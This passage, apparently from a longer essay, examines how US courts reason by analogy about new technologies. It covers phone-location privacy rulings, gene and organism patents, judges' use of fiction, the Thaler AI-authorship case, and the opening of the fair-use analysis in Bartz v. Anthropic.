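Police who arrest someone may search items the person is carrying, such as a wallet or a pack of cigarettes, without a warrant. In *Riley v. California* (2014), the government argued that searching the data on a phone was no different. Chief Justice Roberts replied that this was like saying a ride on horseback is the same as a flight to the moon because both get people from one place to another.

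Roberts supported the joke with facts about how much data phones hold and what kinds. A common smartphone of the time had 16 gigabytes of storage, enough for millions of pages of text or thousands of pictures. It also held things that nobody used to carry in a pocket, such as years of messages, a record of web searches and a history of the owner's movements. The comparison with a container failed completely when the phone displayed data kept on a distant server. Roberts compared a search of that data to finding a key in a suspect's pocket and using it to search a house. The justices unanimously held that the police generally need a warrant to search a phone.

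*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) concerned a phone company's records of the antenna sites a phone had connected to, which show roughly where its owner has been. The government likened them to bank records and dialed telephone numbers, which the Court had left unprotected in the 1970s because customers voluntarily give them to a company. Roberts, writing for a majority of five, again looked at what the data revealed. The records had logged Timothy Carpenter's location about 101 times a day, and almost no one who uses a phone can avoid creating them. He also considered the more precise systems that companies were already developing, so that the ruling would not depend on how accurate Carpenter's records were.

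The Court considered more precise records in *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on June 29, 2026. After a bank robbery in Virginia, police obtained a geofence warrant requiring Google to produce data on every phone within 150 meters of the bank around the time of the crime. Google supplied anonymous data on 19 users. Police narrowed these to nine and then to three, and Google named the three, including Okello Chatrie. The data came from Location History, an optional service that recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, to within 20 meters.

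Justice Kagan, writing for five justices, held that obtaining this data was a search. She found it more revealing than the records in *Carpenter* on each measure, with about 720 readings a day instead of 101. UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) notes that *Carpenter* covered days or months of data, while this ruling concerned a few hours. Kagan left the lower court to decide whether the warrant had made the search reasonable.

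Kagan also called the Location History records a "personal journal", which users consult to remember a restaurant or a walk. The description came from an amicus brief by Google. It is an imperfect fit because people choose what to write in a journal, whereas Location History ran constantly in the background, and Kagan stressed that Google's prompts did not tell users how often it would record them. The mismatch probably made no difference, because her comparison with *Carpenter* could support the result on its own.

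Justice Gorsuch agreed with the result but preferred to ask who owned the data. He called the data an electronic diary and pointed out that drivers who hand their keys to a valet still own the car. Justice Alito, dissenting, imagined Chatrie hiring a travel agency to suggest places to visit and letting it keep a record of his trips. Alito argued that, under the law of the country's first century, Chatrie could not have objected to a grand jury's demand for the agency's records. As with the letter and the postcard, the justices disagreed mainly about which feature should matter.

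The contrast with bank records is still open to criticism. A commentary on TeachPrivacy, a privacy law blog, objects that bank accounts and telephone calls were also indispensable to daily life in the 1970s, and that customers were not freely sharing their data then either. Gorsuch made a similar complaint. The difference that Kagan and Roberts relied on is largely one of degree, though it is a large difference at 720 readings a day.

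### The case for waiting

Some justices prefer to say little about a technology while it is still new. In *City of Ontario v. Quon* (2010), a city had read the text messages on a police officer's work pager. Justice Kennedy warned that judges risk error if they say too much about a new technology "before its role in society has become clear". He assumed the officer had some right to privacy but upheld the search as reasonable, which let the Court avoid setting a general rule. Justice Scalia thought this was a poor excuse for not deciding. Six months later, the judges in *Warshak* ruled on email privacy without waiting.

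Kagan made the best-known remark of this kind in 2023, at the argument in *Gonzalez v. Google*, when she said of herself and her colleagues that "these are not like the nine greatest experts on the Internet". The family of a student killed in a terrorist attack in Paris claimed that YouTube had recommended the attackers' propaganda, and the Court had to consider whether Section 230 protects recommendations. It sent the case back without interpreting the statute, because the family's claim appeared to fail on other grounds.

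Three years later, Kagan wrote the broad ruling in *Chatrie*, and Alito called for modesty. He quoted the Court's warning in a 2025 case about TikTok that it should take care not to "embarrass the future" when judging new technologies. He also argued that the ruling would not help Chatrie because the police had relied on the warrant in good faith.

Waiting also has drawbacks, because people go on using a technology while judges delay ruling on it. Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016, 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. By the time the U.S. Supreme Court ruled, Google had changed Location History so that the police could no longer use it this way.

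## What did courts compare altered genes and organisms to?

In 1980 the US Supreme Court ruled on whether anyone could patent a living organism, and in the same opinion declined to say how dangerous genetic engineering might be. Nobody can patent a product of nature, such as a mineral or a wild plant, however much work it took to find. So judges in the genetics cases had to decide whether an altered bacterium, or a gene taken out of a body, was more like something a person had found or made.

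### An oil-eating bacterium

The microbiologist Ananda Chakrabarty worked with plasmids, small pieces of DNA separate from a cell's chromosomes. Some plasmids enable bacteria to break down a component of crude oil. Chakrabarty moved four of them into a single bacterium, which could then break down several components at once and might help clean up oil spills. He filed a patent application, which belonged to General Electric. The patent examiner allowed claims on the method and on a floating mixture of straw and bacteria, but refused a patent on the bacteria themselves because they were alive and, in his view, products of nature.

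In a companion case to *Diamond v. Chakrabarty* (1980), the patent appeals court had called microorganisms "much more akin to inanimate chemical compositions" than to horses and honeybees. A dissenting judge replied that honeybees, like microorganisms, reproduce and turn other materials into something useful. In *Chakrabarty*, Chief Justice Burger, writing for five justices, did not need to settle this disagreement, because he thought the law distinguished natural things from human-made ones, whether or not they were alive.

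Burger compared the bacterium with a mixture of bacteria that the Court had refused to protect in 1948, in *Funk Brothers*. A seller had discovered that certain soil bacteria could live together without inhibiting each other, and had packaged them for farmers. Each species did only what it had always done, whereas Chakrabarty's bacterium had "markedly different characteristics from any found in nature". Burger gave a full analogy, stating a principle and identifying a difference that mattered under it. Justice Brennan, writing for the four dissenters, did not dispute the biology but argued that Congress had passed special statutes for plants in 1930 and 1970 because it believed the general patent law did not cover living things.

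### The parade of horribles

The Peoples Business Commission (1979), a nonprofit run by the activists Ted Howard and Jeremy Rifkin, had sent the Court a long list of warnings. It argued that plant patents had encouraged farmers to grow a few uniform varieties, which left American corn vulnerable to a blight that destroyed nearly 15 percent of the crop in 1970. The Commission doubted that General Electric's bacterium would die at sea once it ran out of oil, as it did in the laboratory, and wrote that "there is no recalling a life form". It also predicted that mammals, including humans, would be manufactured to specification.

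These warnings varied in quality. The corn blight had happened, and the doubt about the laboratory test concerned the organism in the case, but the manufacture of humans had little to do with an oil-eating bacterium. Burger called them all "a gruesome parade of horribles" and quoted Hamlet on preferring familiar ills to unknown ones. He then wrote that the justices were "without competence" either to dismiss the warnings as fantasies or to act on them, and that the critics should take them to Congress and the executive. In a footnote, he noted that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal medical research agency, had already issued safety guidelines. But those covered only research that NIH sponsored, and in the footnote Burger did not respond to the Commission's statement that private companies followed them only voluntarily, or to its allegation that the companies were not in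 fact complying.

Declining to assess the danger was probably not neutral. Burger wrote that refusing patents would no more stop scientists than King Canute could command the tides, though he conceded that it might slow them down. The critics' argument was largely about speed, since they thought patents would draw money into the industry before anyone understood the hazards. Genentech, a biotechnology company supporting Chakrabarty, agreed that patents would speed up development and welcomed this, telling the Court that the patent system's job was to generate "greater momentum". Allowing the patent would therefore probably increase whatever risk there was, though refusing it would have delayed any benefits.

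The ruling was neutral in a narrower sense. The patent statute requires an invention to be new and useful, and contains no general test of whether the technology is safe. Burger applied it as he would have for a harmless invention and left Congress free to change it. But his reading meant that opponents of such patents had to persuade Congress to act, whereas under Brennan's reading the industry would have had to. The remark about Canute was exaggerated, but the ruling does not meet the distortion test because the result depended on the statute and on an accurate account of how the bacterium differed from natural ones.

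Five years later, a federal appeals court in Washington delayed an experiment because of its possible hazards. University of California scientists had altered bacteria so that they no longer helped frost form, and wanted to spray them on crops outdoors. NIH approved the experiment, and environmental groups sued. One was the Foundation on Economic Trends, through which Rifkin brought legal challenges to biotechnology (EBSCO, 2021). Federal law required NIH to examine an experiment's possible environmental consequences before approving it. In *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985), the court held that NIH had not adequately considered whether the release needed a full environmental impact statement. The judges were especially concerned that NIH had barely discussed how far the bacteria might spread.

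The judges in *Heckler* knew no more microbiology than Burger did, but they had an easier question to decide under their statute. They only had to determine whether the agency had properly examined whether the bacteria were dangerous, which a generalist can often tell from the agency's file. A plaintiff who fears a technology, including AI, is therefore in a stronger position under a law that requires someone to study the risk. Such a law may only delay the technology, however. In *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Thomas* (1986), a trial judge upheld a permit from the Environmental Protection Agency for a company to test altered bacteria.

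### Leaves, cookies and baseball bats

A gene is a stretch of DNA, a chain of units called nucleotides whose order carries information for building proteins. In human genes, the parts that carry this information (exons) usually alternate with parts that do not (introns). The cell copies the whole gene into a related molecule, RNA, then cuts out the introns and uses the rest as instructions for a protein. Scientists can copy the edited RNA back into DNA, producing complementary DNA (cDNA), which contains the exons without the introns.

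Myriad Genetics found the location and sequence of two genes, BRCA1 and BRCA2. Some mutations in them raise a woman's risk of breast cancer from about 12 or 13 percent to between 50 and 80 percent. Myriad patented the genes' cDNA and the genes themselves in "isolated" form, meaning separated from the rest of the chromosome. One claim covered any isolated piece of BRCA1 at least 15 nucleotides long. The company used its patents to stop other laboratories from testing patients, and doctors, patients and others sued.

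The patent appeals court upheld the claims on isolated DNA by two votes to one. Judge Lourie reasoned that an isolated gene is a new molecule, because isolating it means breaking the covalent bonds that join its two ends to the rest of the DNA chain. Judge Bryson, dissenting, answered that there is "no magic to a chemical bond" and that the sequence stayed the same. He compared isolating a gene to snapping a leaf from a tree. Lourie replied that anyone can snap off a leaf, while isolating a gene takes skill and creates a new chemical. Judge Moore voted with Lourie but thought the broken bonds were not enough by themselves. She also relied on the Patent Office's long practice of granting such patents and on the fact that companies had counted on it.

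At the Supreme Court in April 2013, the lawyers and justices tried several more comparisons. Christopher Hansen, for the challengers, returned to the leaf. According to *Patentability of DNA sequences* (2013), he said that a person who picks a leaf and finds that swallowing it does some good cannot patent the leaf, but might be able to patent a method of using it. Carlson Caspers' *What Exactly Did Myriad Invent?* reports that Justice Sotomayor said she could bake cookies but could not imagine getting a patent on the salt, flour and eggs. Myriad's lawyer, Gregory Castanias, compared the gene to a baseball bat, which doesn't exist until someone "isolates" it from a tree. JURIST's *Supreme Court hears oral arguments on gene patent case* (2013) explains that a person has to decide where to start and stop cutting for both the bat and the gene. Chief Justice Roberts objected that snipping a branch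 at both ends does not produce a bat.

The bat was a poor comparison for Myriad. A bat is useful because its shape differs from anything in the tree, but isolated BRCA1 is useful for testing because its sequence matches the one in a patient's cells. SCOTUSblog wrote that the example might be "ominous" for the company, since it made people picture a natural thing and then something quite different that a person had made from it. The leaf was a closer comparison, but it works only if separation changes nothing important, which the two sides disputed.

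In the appeals court, the government's lawyers proposed a test based on an imaginary "magic microscope" that could see DNA inside the body. If the microscope could find a claimed molecule there, nobody should be able to patent that molecule. It would find the BRCA1 sequence on chromosome 17 but not the cDNA, which lacks the introns that the gene in the chromosome still has. The rule was clear enough to dispute, and Lourie rejected it because seeing a piece of DNA that is still attached to a chromosome is not the same as having it separate and ready to use.

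### The fragments in the blood

The appeals court had stated, without citing a scientific source, that the isolated DNA molecules "are not found in nature." Eric Lander, a geneticist who had helped lead the Human Genome Project, told the Supreme Court that the body makes such molecules all the time, and that the argument over the appeals court's comparisons to leaves and kidneys had been unnecessary. In *Brief for Amicus Curiae Eric S. Lander in Support of Neither Party*, he wrote that many billions of cells die every day, and enzymes cut their DNA into fragments by breaking the same covalent bonds. The fragments, which range from under 100 nucleotides to more than 80,000, circulate in the blood. Researchers had read the whole genome of a fetus from fragments in the mother's blood, and their published data included pieces of BRCA1 and BRCA2.

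In *Sorry you asked?*, Cook-Deegan, Geary and colleagues (2024) count six justices who cited the briefs of Lander and the government during the argument. Justice Breyer asked Castanias whether Lander's brief was wrong, according to KEI's *SCOTUS Oral Arguments in AMP v. Myriad Genetics*.

The Court nevertheless decided *Association for Molecular Pathology v. Myriad Genetics* (2013) on another ground. Justice Thomas held that isolated DNA is a product of nature and that nobody can patent it merely for having isolated it. He compared Myriad's claims only with the earlier products in *Funk Brothers* and *Chakrabarty*, and didn't mention the leaf, cookie or bat. He even wrote that isolating DNA "creates a nonnaturally occurring molecule", the premise Lander had disputed, but thought this did not help Myriad because its patents were about information. If they had covered one particular molecule,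 a competitor could have avoided the claims on whole genes by isolating the gene with one extra pair of nucleotides, which Myriad would obviously not have accepted.

Lander's evidence may have made the justices more confident, but *After Myriad* finds that the opinion's reasoning closely followed Bryson's dissent and the government's briefs, including on cDNA. Thomas held that Myriad could patent cDNA because a laboratory technician "unquestionably creates something new" when making it. He made an exception for pieces so short that they contain no introns to remove, since those may be identical to natural DNA. Viral enzymes occasionally copy RNA back into DNA inside a cell, so nature could in principle produce the same molecule by chance. Thomas said that such a rare event did not matter, and the challengers had not shown that it had ever produced the BRCA1 cDNA.

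Cook-Deegan and colleagues call this combination incoherent. The Court rejected the patents on isolated DNA because the information was natural, then accepted cDNA because the molecule was new, although cDNA carries the same instructions for the protein. No intron-free version of the gene normally exists in human DNA, but one does exist in the cell's RNA. Defending Thomas on the ground that the sequence itself differs therefore depends on the chemical difference between RNA and DNA. The criticism has some merit, but it applies to the Court's choice of principle, since the opinion correctly describes how cDNA differs from the gene.

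Justice Scalia agreed with the result but did not join the opinion's explanation of genetics or its other passages on molecular biology. He wrote that he could not affirm those details "on my own knowledge or even my own belief". After studying the lower courts' opinions and the expert briefs, he was prepared to affirm that the isolated DNA was identical to the same portion in its natural state, and that cDNA was a synthetic creation not normally present in nature. Blackman (2013), in the blog post *Scalia*, reads this as a refusal to take judicial notice of the other details.

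Scalia had some reason to be cautious. Thomas wrote that messenger RNA "creates amino acids", but the cell uses it to join existing amino acids into a protein. The ruling did not depend on this mistake. Scalia's two statements were enough to decide the case, but calling the two pieces of DNA "identical" still required a judgment that the sequence matters and the broken bonds at the ends do not.

The Supreme Court's ruling does not meet the distortion test, since correcting Thomas's remark about unnatural molecules would only have strengthened the result on isolated DNA. The appeals court's ruling came closer, because Lourie described isolated DNA as a new chemical and relied on the implication that such molecules do not occur in the body. That was false for many of the fragments in Myriad's claims. Whether Lander's facts would have changed the appeals court's decision depends on Moore, who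 cast the second vote and had other reasons for it.

### Who copied the soybeans?

A month before *Myriad*, the Court had considered an invention that makes copies of itself. Monsanto had patented soybeans that survive the weedkiller glyphosate. It let farmers plant the beans for one season and sell the crop, but not save any of it for replanting. Vernon Bowman, an Indiana farmer, followed these terms for his first crop each year. For his riskier second crop, he bought cheap beans that a grain elevator sold for food and animal feed, expecting many to have Monsanto's trait. He planted them, sprayed the field with glyphosate, and saved beans from the surviving plants for the next year, harvesting eight crops this way.

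Someone who buys a patented product may normally use or resell it, but may not make new copies. In *Bowman v. Monsanto* (2013), Bowman argued that he had only used the beans in the ordinary way. He added that soybeans sprout by themselves, so the bean had made the copies. Justice Kagan, writing for a unanimous Court, called this the "blame-the-bean defense" and rejected it. Bowman had chosen the beans, timed their planting, killed the plants without the trait and saved seed from the rest. She concluded that he, "and not the bean", had controlled the reproduction.

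The Center for Food Safety, an advocacy group, complained that the ruling credited farmers with what nature does, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Farmer loses seed patent case*. The biology is fair, since no farmer assembles a soybean's DNA. But Kagan asked who had arranged the copying and kept it going for eight generations. She did not deny that the plant did the copying, and a fuller account of plant reproduction would not have changed the answer. The ruling therefore does not meet the distortion test. SCOTUSblog presumed that the justices were also influenced by the severe consequences for Monsanto if buyers could copy its seed freely.

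Kagan limited the ruling to Bowman's situation and said that self-copying inventions were becoming more common and more complex. In another case, she wrote, the copying might happen outside the buyer's control, or it might be a necessary but incidental step in using the product for something else. She pointed to a rule that lets the owner of a copy of a computer program make another if running the program requires it.

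## When do judges reason from novels and films?

Chief Justice Burger quoted *Hamlet* in *Chakrabarty* as decoration, and the Court could have allowed the patent without the quotation. Judges also use fiction as shorthand for a future they fear, as a hypothetical case for testing a rule, and occasionally as a substitute for evidence. The last use is the most likely to leave a court with a false belief, though a judge who begins with any of the other uses can end up treating fiction as evidence.

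An ornamental reference to fiction is easy to recognize because deleting it leaves the reasoning intact. *Kimble v. Marvel* (2015) was a dispute over royalties for a toy that shoots foam string from the wrist. Justice Kagan refused to overrule an old patent precedent and cited a Spider-Man comic for the idea that great power brings great responsibility. Her argument for keeping the precedent relied on the value of settled law and did not depend on the comic.

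### Orwell's helicopter and the psychics of *Minority Report*

In *Florida v. Riley* (1989), the Supreme Court held that police hadn't needed a warrant when they looked through gaps in a greenhouse roof from a helicopter 400 feet up and saw marijuana. Justice Brennan, dissenting, quoted a passage from *Nineteen Eighty-Four* in which a police helicopter snoops into people's windows, and asked who could read it "without a shudder". He used the novel to warn where the rule might lead, not to prove anything about what the Florida police had done.

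At the 2011 argument in *United States v. Jones*, Justice Breyer told the government's lawyer that a win for the government would produce "what sounds like 1984". He had already explained that the police could then follow every citizen's public movements around the clock, so the novel's title was shorthand for a claim the lawyer could answer. The government lost on the narrower ground that officers had physically attached a tracking device to a car. The Terminator, which came up in *Musk v. OpenAI*, is the same kind of shorthand.

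Using a story as shorthand misleads when the story differs from the technology on the point in dispute. For predictive policing, in which software forecasts crime, the usual reference is *Minority Report*, a 2002 film about police who arrest people for murders that three psychics have foreseen. The psychics identify the killer and are nearly always right, so the film is mostly about whether it is fair to punish someone for a crime that hasn't happened. Many real programs forecast only where crime is likely, and people disagree about whether those forecasts are accurate.

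That disagreement appeared in the Fourth Circuit's *United States v. Curry* (2020). Officers in Richmond, Virginia, heard gunshots and stopped several men nearby without suspecting any of them in particular. The majority held the stop unlawful. Judge Wilkinson, dissenting, called the ruling "a gut-punch to predictive policing" and cited studies of its benefits. Judge Wynn, who agreed with the majority, looked at what those sources explained. According to one, Richmond's software used past crimes, the weather, the time of day and the phases of the moon, and had helped cut major crime by 21 percent. The source did not explain how the software produced its maps.

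Wynn also quoted the law professor Elizabeth Joh on a feedback loop in which police go where the program sends them, record more crime there, and so produce data that seem to confirm the forecast. A judge with the film in mind could easily miss this problem, because the psychics' visions don't depend on police records. Wynn concluded that judges "must understand how those technologies work" before ruling on them.

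### Jack Bauer's record

Justice Scalia's 2007 remarks about the television series *24* began as a hypothetical case. Its hero, the federal agent Jack Bauer, tortures suspects to stop terrorist attacks. *Antonin Scalia Studies Law at the Jack Bauer School of Torture Justification*, published in In These Times, reproduces an account by Colin Freeze of the Globe and Mail. Senior judges from North America and Europe were discussing torture and terrorism law when a Canadian judge remarked that security agencies, thankfully, do not ask "What would Jack Bauer do?" Scalia defended Bauer and asked whether any jury would convict him. In a longer quotation in The Dish's *Scalia and Torture* (2007), Scalia said that the question was "whether we believe in these absolutes".

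An invented case is a fair way to ask what a principle implies. Anyone who thinks torture should always be a crime ought to be able to say what should happen to an agent who used it to save a city, even though the case is fictional.

But Scalia also said, "Jack Bauer saved Los Angeles", and added that Bauer had saved hundreds of thousands of lives. He was treating the script as if it were a record of real results. *24*'s writers decided that the prisoner knew about the bomb, that pain would make him tell the truth, and that Bauer would have time to act on it. We can't learn from the series whether real interrogations go this way, because the writers could just as easily have made the torture fail. A story can alert a judge to a possibility that nobody had considered, and a vivid one may well make that possibility feel likely, but it can't show how likely the possibility is.

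The Dish objected that Jack Bauer, the hero of *24*, does not exist. *Nino Scalia, Your Hairshirt Is Showing* (Harper's, 2008) complained that Scalia had "repeatedly cited" the show in a speech as authority for his views on torture. That seems overstated, since by Freeze's account Scalia was answering another judge's joke on a panel, and no case depended on his answer.

Judges make a milder version of the same mistake with Sherlock Holmes. *The fan-judges* (Davies, 2017) describes American judges who encourage others in the legal system to behave like Holmes. Holmes's deductions are correct because Arthur Conan Doyle arranged the clues, so they are a poor guide to how much a real detective can infer.

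### How often judges cite fiction

Judges seldom cite fiction openly. *Citing Fiction* (2008), by the law professor M. Todd Henderson, surveyed more than two million federal appellate opinions spanning a hundred years and found 543 references to works of fiction. It classed 236 of these, or about one for every 10,000 opinions, as "literary", meaning that the judge used them to stir the reader's emotions. About half of the 543 references concerned the law's delays, the meaning of legal terms or the role of courts.

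*Literary Works in Legal Fiction* (2010), a blog summary of Henderson's article, reports that Orwell led the list with 61 citations, 45 of them for emotional effect. Shakespeare had 35 citations, including only seven for emotional effect, and Kafka had 34, including 25 for emotional effect. Henderson excluded loose uses of "Orwellian" and "Kafkaesque". In the Supreme Court, 63 percent of literary citations appeared in dissents, as Brennan's did in *Riley*, and only 27 percent in majority opinions. A few justices also account for much of the total. Only 21 of the 110 justices who had served by then had cited any of the authors or works in the survey, and most of the Supreme Court's references to Orwell came from Brennan and Douglas.

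In *Literary Justice*, Dodson and Dodson (2015) searched the opinions of the justices then on the Supreme Court for references to 91 major authors, then read each case to check that the reference showed some knowledge of the work. By their raw figures, Scalia came first, with 39 references in 813 opinions, and Breyer second, with 15 in 430. Shakespeare and Lewis Carroll had 16 references each, and Orwell had eight.

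The essay was meant as light entertainment and disclaimed any serious conclusion about the justices. Its method also limits what it can show about technology. Literary Hub's *Was Antonin Scalia the Most Literary Supreme Court Justice?*, a reprint, explains that the search left out popular fiction. References to Spider-Man, *24* or *Star Trek* would not have counted. The search did include H.G. Wells and Mary Shelley, who wrote *Frankenstein*, but found no reference to either.

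Different counting rules give very different totals. Kristin Gerdy Kyle, another law professor, searched for famous characters and settings as well as authors and works. University of Texas' *Literary References* (2022) reports that this search found 470 federal appellate opinions with literary references between 1997 and 2012. Sherlock Holmes was the most mentioned character, and Big Brother came sixth among characters and settings. Dorf on Law's *Kafkaesque Jurisprudence* (2007) reports 187 uses of the word "Kafkaesque" in a search of all federal cases, more than five times Henderson's figure for Kafka.

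None of these counts measures influence. Henderson argued that if fiction taught judges how to solve real problems, they would cite it more, since judges cite what affects their decisions. In TeachPrivacy's *Judicial Citations to Literature*, the privacy scholar Daniel Solove replied that judges often rely on things they never cite, including law review articles and philosophy, and that few would admit to deciding a case because of Dickens. Reading Orwell might shape how a judge thinks about surveillance without being the reason for any particular ruling.

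Citing a book doesn't show that it influenced the decision. *The Use of Rhetorical Sources by the US Supreme Court* found that the pattern of citations fits a strategic explanation, in which justices use rhetorical sources when their legitimacy is lowest, such as when they overturn a precedent. If judges use novels in the same way, they may turn to them only after making up their minds.

A search for authors' names also misses fiction that has passed into ordinary language. The word "robot" comes from a 1920 play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek. In cases Calo collected, judges applied the word to people, saying that a judge must not apply the law robotically, that a robotic witness is not to be trusted, and that someone under another person's robotic control might escape punishment. These uses all assume that a robot has no discretion. Calo thinks judges will have to revisit that idea as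 real machines become less predictable.

### Did Big Brother narrow privacy law?

Solove argues that Orwell had this kind of unspoken influence on privacy law. In *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, a single government watches everyone, hunts for secrets and keeps people obedient through fear of being seen. Lawyers who picture privacy this way look for surveillance, an exposed secret or a citizen afraid of being watched.

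Commercial databases often involve none of these. Many companies each hold dull facts about a person, such as what they bought and where they live, and perhaps no human ever looks at the records. The harm comes when an organization uses the file to make a decision about someone who doesn't know what is in it and can't correct its mistakes. Solove thought this harm was better described by Kafka's *The Trial*, in which officials arrest Josef K. but never tell him the charge, and a court he doesn't understand keeps papers he can't see.

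If Solove is right, the Orwellian picture narrowed the law by leading courts to protect secrets and neglect what happens to information after people hand it over. That would fit the Supreme Court's refusal in the 1970s to protect bank records. But the Court's stated reason was that customers share this information voluntarily, and a judge could believe that without having read Orwell. The justices who cited Orwell most were also strong defenders of privacy. That makes his influence hard to prove, though it doesn't refute Solove, because a judge can want more privacy protection and still focus too narrowly on secrets.

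The later rulings in *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* extended protection to data that companies hold. Both concerned police tracing people's movements, which the Big Brother metaphor describes fairly well. The rulings do little for someone who loses a job offer because a company's file is wrong. Kafka's novel is no better as evidence than Orwell's, so its value here depends on other sources showing that files contain errors and that organizations act on those errors.

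### A picture with no human author

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, mentioned an android from *Star Trek* in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), its ruling on whether a machine can be an author. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler had built a program called the Creativity Machine, which produced a picture he titled *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*. In 2019 he applied to register the copyright, naming the machine as sole author and himself as owner. He described the picture as "Created autonomously by machine".

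Nobody tested that description, although Thaler had built the program and a court might have wanted to know how much of the picture was his own choice. He twice told the Copyright Office that the work lacked traditional human authorship, and the Office accepted this and refused registration. When he later told a trial judge that he had instructed and directed the program, the judge held that he had raised the point too late. The appeal therefore concerned a picture that, by Thaler's own account, had no human author.

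The Copyright Act of 1976 does not define "author". Judge Millett, writing for a unanimous panel, worked out the meaning from provisions that would make little sense for a machine:

- An author owns the copyright as soon as the work exists, and so must be able to own property.
- Copyright usually lasts for the author's life plus 70 years.
- A widow, widower, children or grandchildren can inherit the author's right to end a transfer of the copyright.
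- A transfer of ownership needs the owner's signature.
- Unpublished works have protection whatever the author's nationality or domicile.
- Joint authors must intend to merge their contributions, whereas machines, Millett wrote, "lack minds and do not intend anything".
- The Act mentions machines only as tools, with owners who maintain and repair them.

Millett argued that the provisions, read together, assume a human being. She did not treat each one as a requirement. Married women in the nineteenth century, for example, wrote copyrighted books when the law did not let them own the copyrights.

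History supported the same conclusion. The Copyright Office had adopted a rule requiring a human author in 1973, and Millett inferred that Congress accepted the rule when it used the word "author" again in 1976. In 1978, a commission that Congress had set up to study new technology reported that a computer, like a camera or a typewriter, is "an inert instrument".

If an employee writes something as part of the job, the employer counts as its author, which weakens this reading. Millett answered that the Act only says the employer is "considered the author". Emory Law's *Human and Nonhuman Authorship in Thaler v. Perlmutter* dismisses this as "a minor linguistic wrinkle" and offers a better answer. Humans still create the works that companies own, at least before AI, and dividing a film's copyright among everyone who worked on it would be unmanageable. Neither reason applies to a machine working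 alone. Wolters Kluwer's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* also finds the textual argument less than convincing, and notes that the Office's "longstanding" rule was only three years old in 1976. Both commentaries still support the result.

### Would the ruling stand without Data?

Millett mentioned Data, the android in *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, when she answered a policy argument. Thaler had said that the rule would discourage people from building and using creative machines. Millett replied that people can still own what they make with the help of AI, and that machines do not respond to economic incentives. She conceded that this might change, and wrote that science fiction is full of creative machines that "far exceed the capacities of current generative artificial intelligence". She wrote that Data "might be worse than ChatGPT at writing poetry", but has intelligence comparable to a human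 being's. The opinion cites a 1992 episode and quotes a line from Data's poem to his cat. Millett concluded that Congress and the Copyright Office could deal with such machines when they arrived.

This example is harmless as a hypothetical but would fail as evidence. A human scriptwriter wrote Data's poem and made it stilted as a joke, so comparing it with ChatGPT's verse can't show how two machines differ. Data is also an odd example of a machine that might respond to economic incentives, since the people of his century have largely given up money. Intelligence doesn't guarantee that a machine would respond to them either, because a very capable machine might still want nothing that copyright could give it.

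The holding rests on the text and history of the Copyright Act and would stand without the reference to the android Data. Millett also said that policy arguments like Thaler's were for Congress. When the government later described the ruling to the Supreme Court, its *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition* (Sauer, Shumate and colleagues, 2026) summarized the statutory provisions and did not mention Data. Some readers gave the android more weight. eWeek's *AI Art Copyright Denied* called the passage a "colorful critique by the bench" and a reminder that machines can only simulate creativity, though the court had not held that they can only simulate it.

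A more serious criticism is that the judges assumed machines only carry out instructions. Rosen (2025), in *Another Courtroom Loss for AI Creations, as “Automatoners” Prevail Again*, attributes to American courts the view that machines "only slavishly emulate their programmers". Thaler told Rosen that computers have lifespans, because they wear out in five to ten years, and that DABUS, the Creativity Machine's successor, has a "neural fingerprint" better than any signature. These replies miss the legal point, because the statute measures copyright by a human life and a computer has no surviving spouse.

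The 1978 report also stated that a computer does "only what it is directed to do", which is a poor description of a program whose behavior comes from training, because nobody specifies each picture it will produce. But Millett quoted the report to show what lawmakers in the 1970s meant by "author", and a mistaken belief about computers can still be good evidence of what the people who held it meant by a word. The court had also accepted, for the purposes of the case, that the Creativity Machine made the picture by itself, so describing the machine as more independent would not have helped Thaler.

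Millett's statement that machines lack minds is more open to challenge, because it concerns machines today and the opinion cites no evidence for it. But it supported only one of seven textual points, none of which was essential by itself, so *Thaler* does not meet the distortion test.

The D.C. Circuit refused to rehear the case in May 2025, and Thaler went to the Supreme Court. Groups on both sides of the authorship debate asked the justices to clarify the law, according to IPWatchdog's *Supreme Court Denies Thaler’s Latest Attempt to Register Copyright to AI-Generated Image* (2026). *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright* (Bomboy, 2026) reports that the Court declined to hear the case on March 2, 2026, without comment. A denial of review does not endorse the lower court's ruling, and Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether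 AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026) notes that the justices could still take up human authorship in another case.

The copyright scholar William Patry, who regarded the application as a publicity stunt, objected in Patry Copyright Blog's *Thaler* (2025) that the case had not addressed the real issue of how much human authorship is enough. Wolters Kluwer names *Allen v. Perlmutter* as the case to test whether someone who prompts an AI system can be the author of what it produces. The Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that, with the technology of the time, prompts alone do not give users enough control to be authors. That is a factual claim about how AI systems work, and a court's mistake about it could change the result of a case like *Allen*.

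## Does a model learn like a pupil or copy like a machine?

*Thaler* was about who owns what a program produces, but most copyright suits over generative AI (programs that produce text, images or sound) are about the material developers use to train it. Developers copy millions of books, articles and pictures, usually without asking permission. In the United States this is infringement unless a defense applies, and their main defense is fair use.

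A judge deciding fair use weighs four factors. The purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original have mattered most in the AI cases. A use is easier to defend if it is what lawyers call transformative, meaning that it does something different from the original work, as Google did when it scanned library books to build a search tool. The defendant has to show that the use was fair.

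### Two judges and a classroom

In June 2025, two judges of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on this defense two days apart. Judge William Alsup, the programmer who had presided over the first Oracle trial, decided *Bartz v. Anthropic* in his *Order on Fair Use* (2025). Andrea Bartz and two other authors had sued Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books. It had also bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned the pages.

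The authors introduced the comparison with a human reader. They argued that training Claude on their books was like using the books to teach a person to read and write, and that they should be able to forbid it. This was a bad argument to choose, because copyright doesn't let an author forbid anyone to learn from a book. Alsup replied that people have read, memorized and absorbed books for centuries, and that charging them each time they recalled one would be "unthinkable". He then used the comparison himself, likening Anthropic's models to "any reader aspiring to be a writer", and found the training "spectacularly" transformative.

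The authors also warned that models like Claude would bring an explosion of books competing with theirs. Alsup assumed this was true but wrote that the complaint was no different from objecting that "training schoolchildren to write well" would have the same result.

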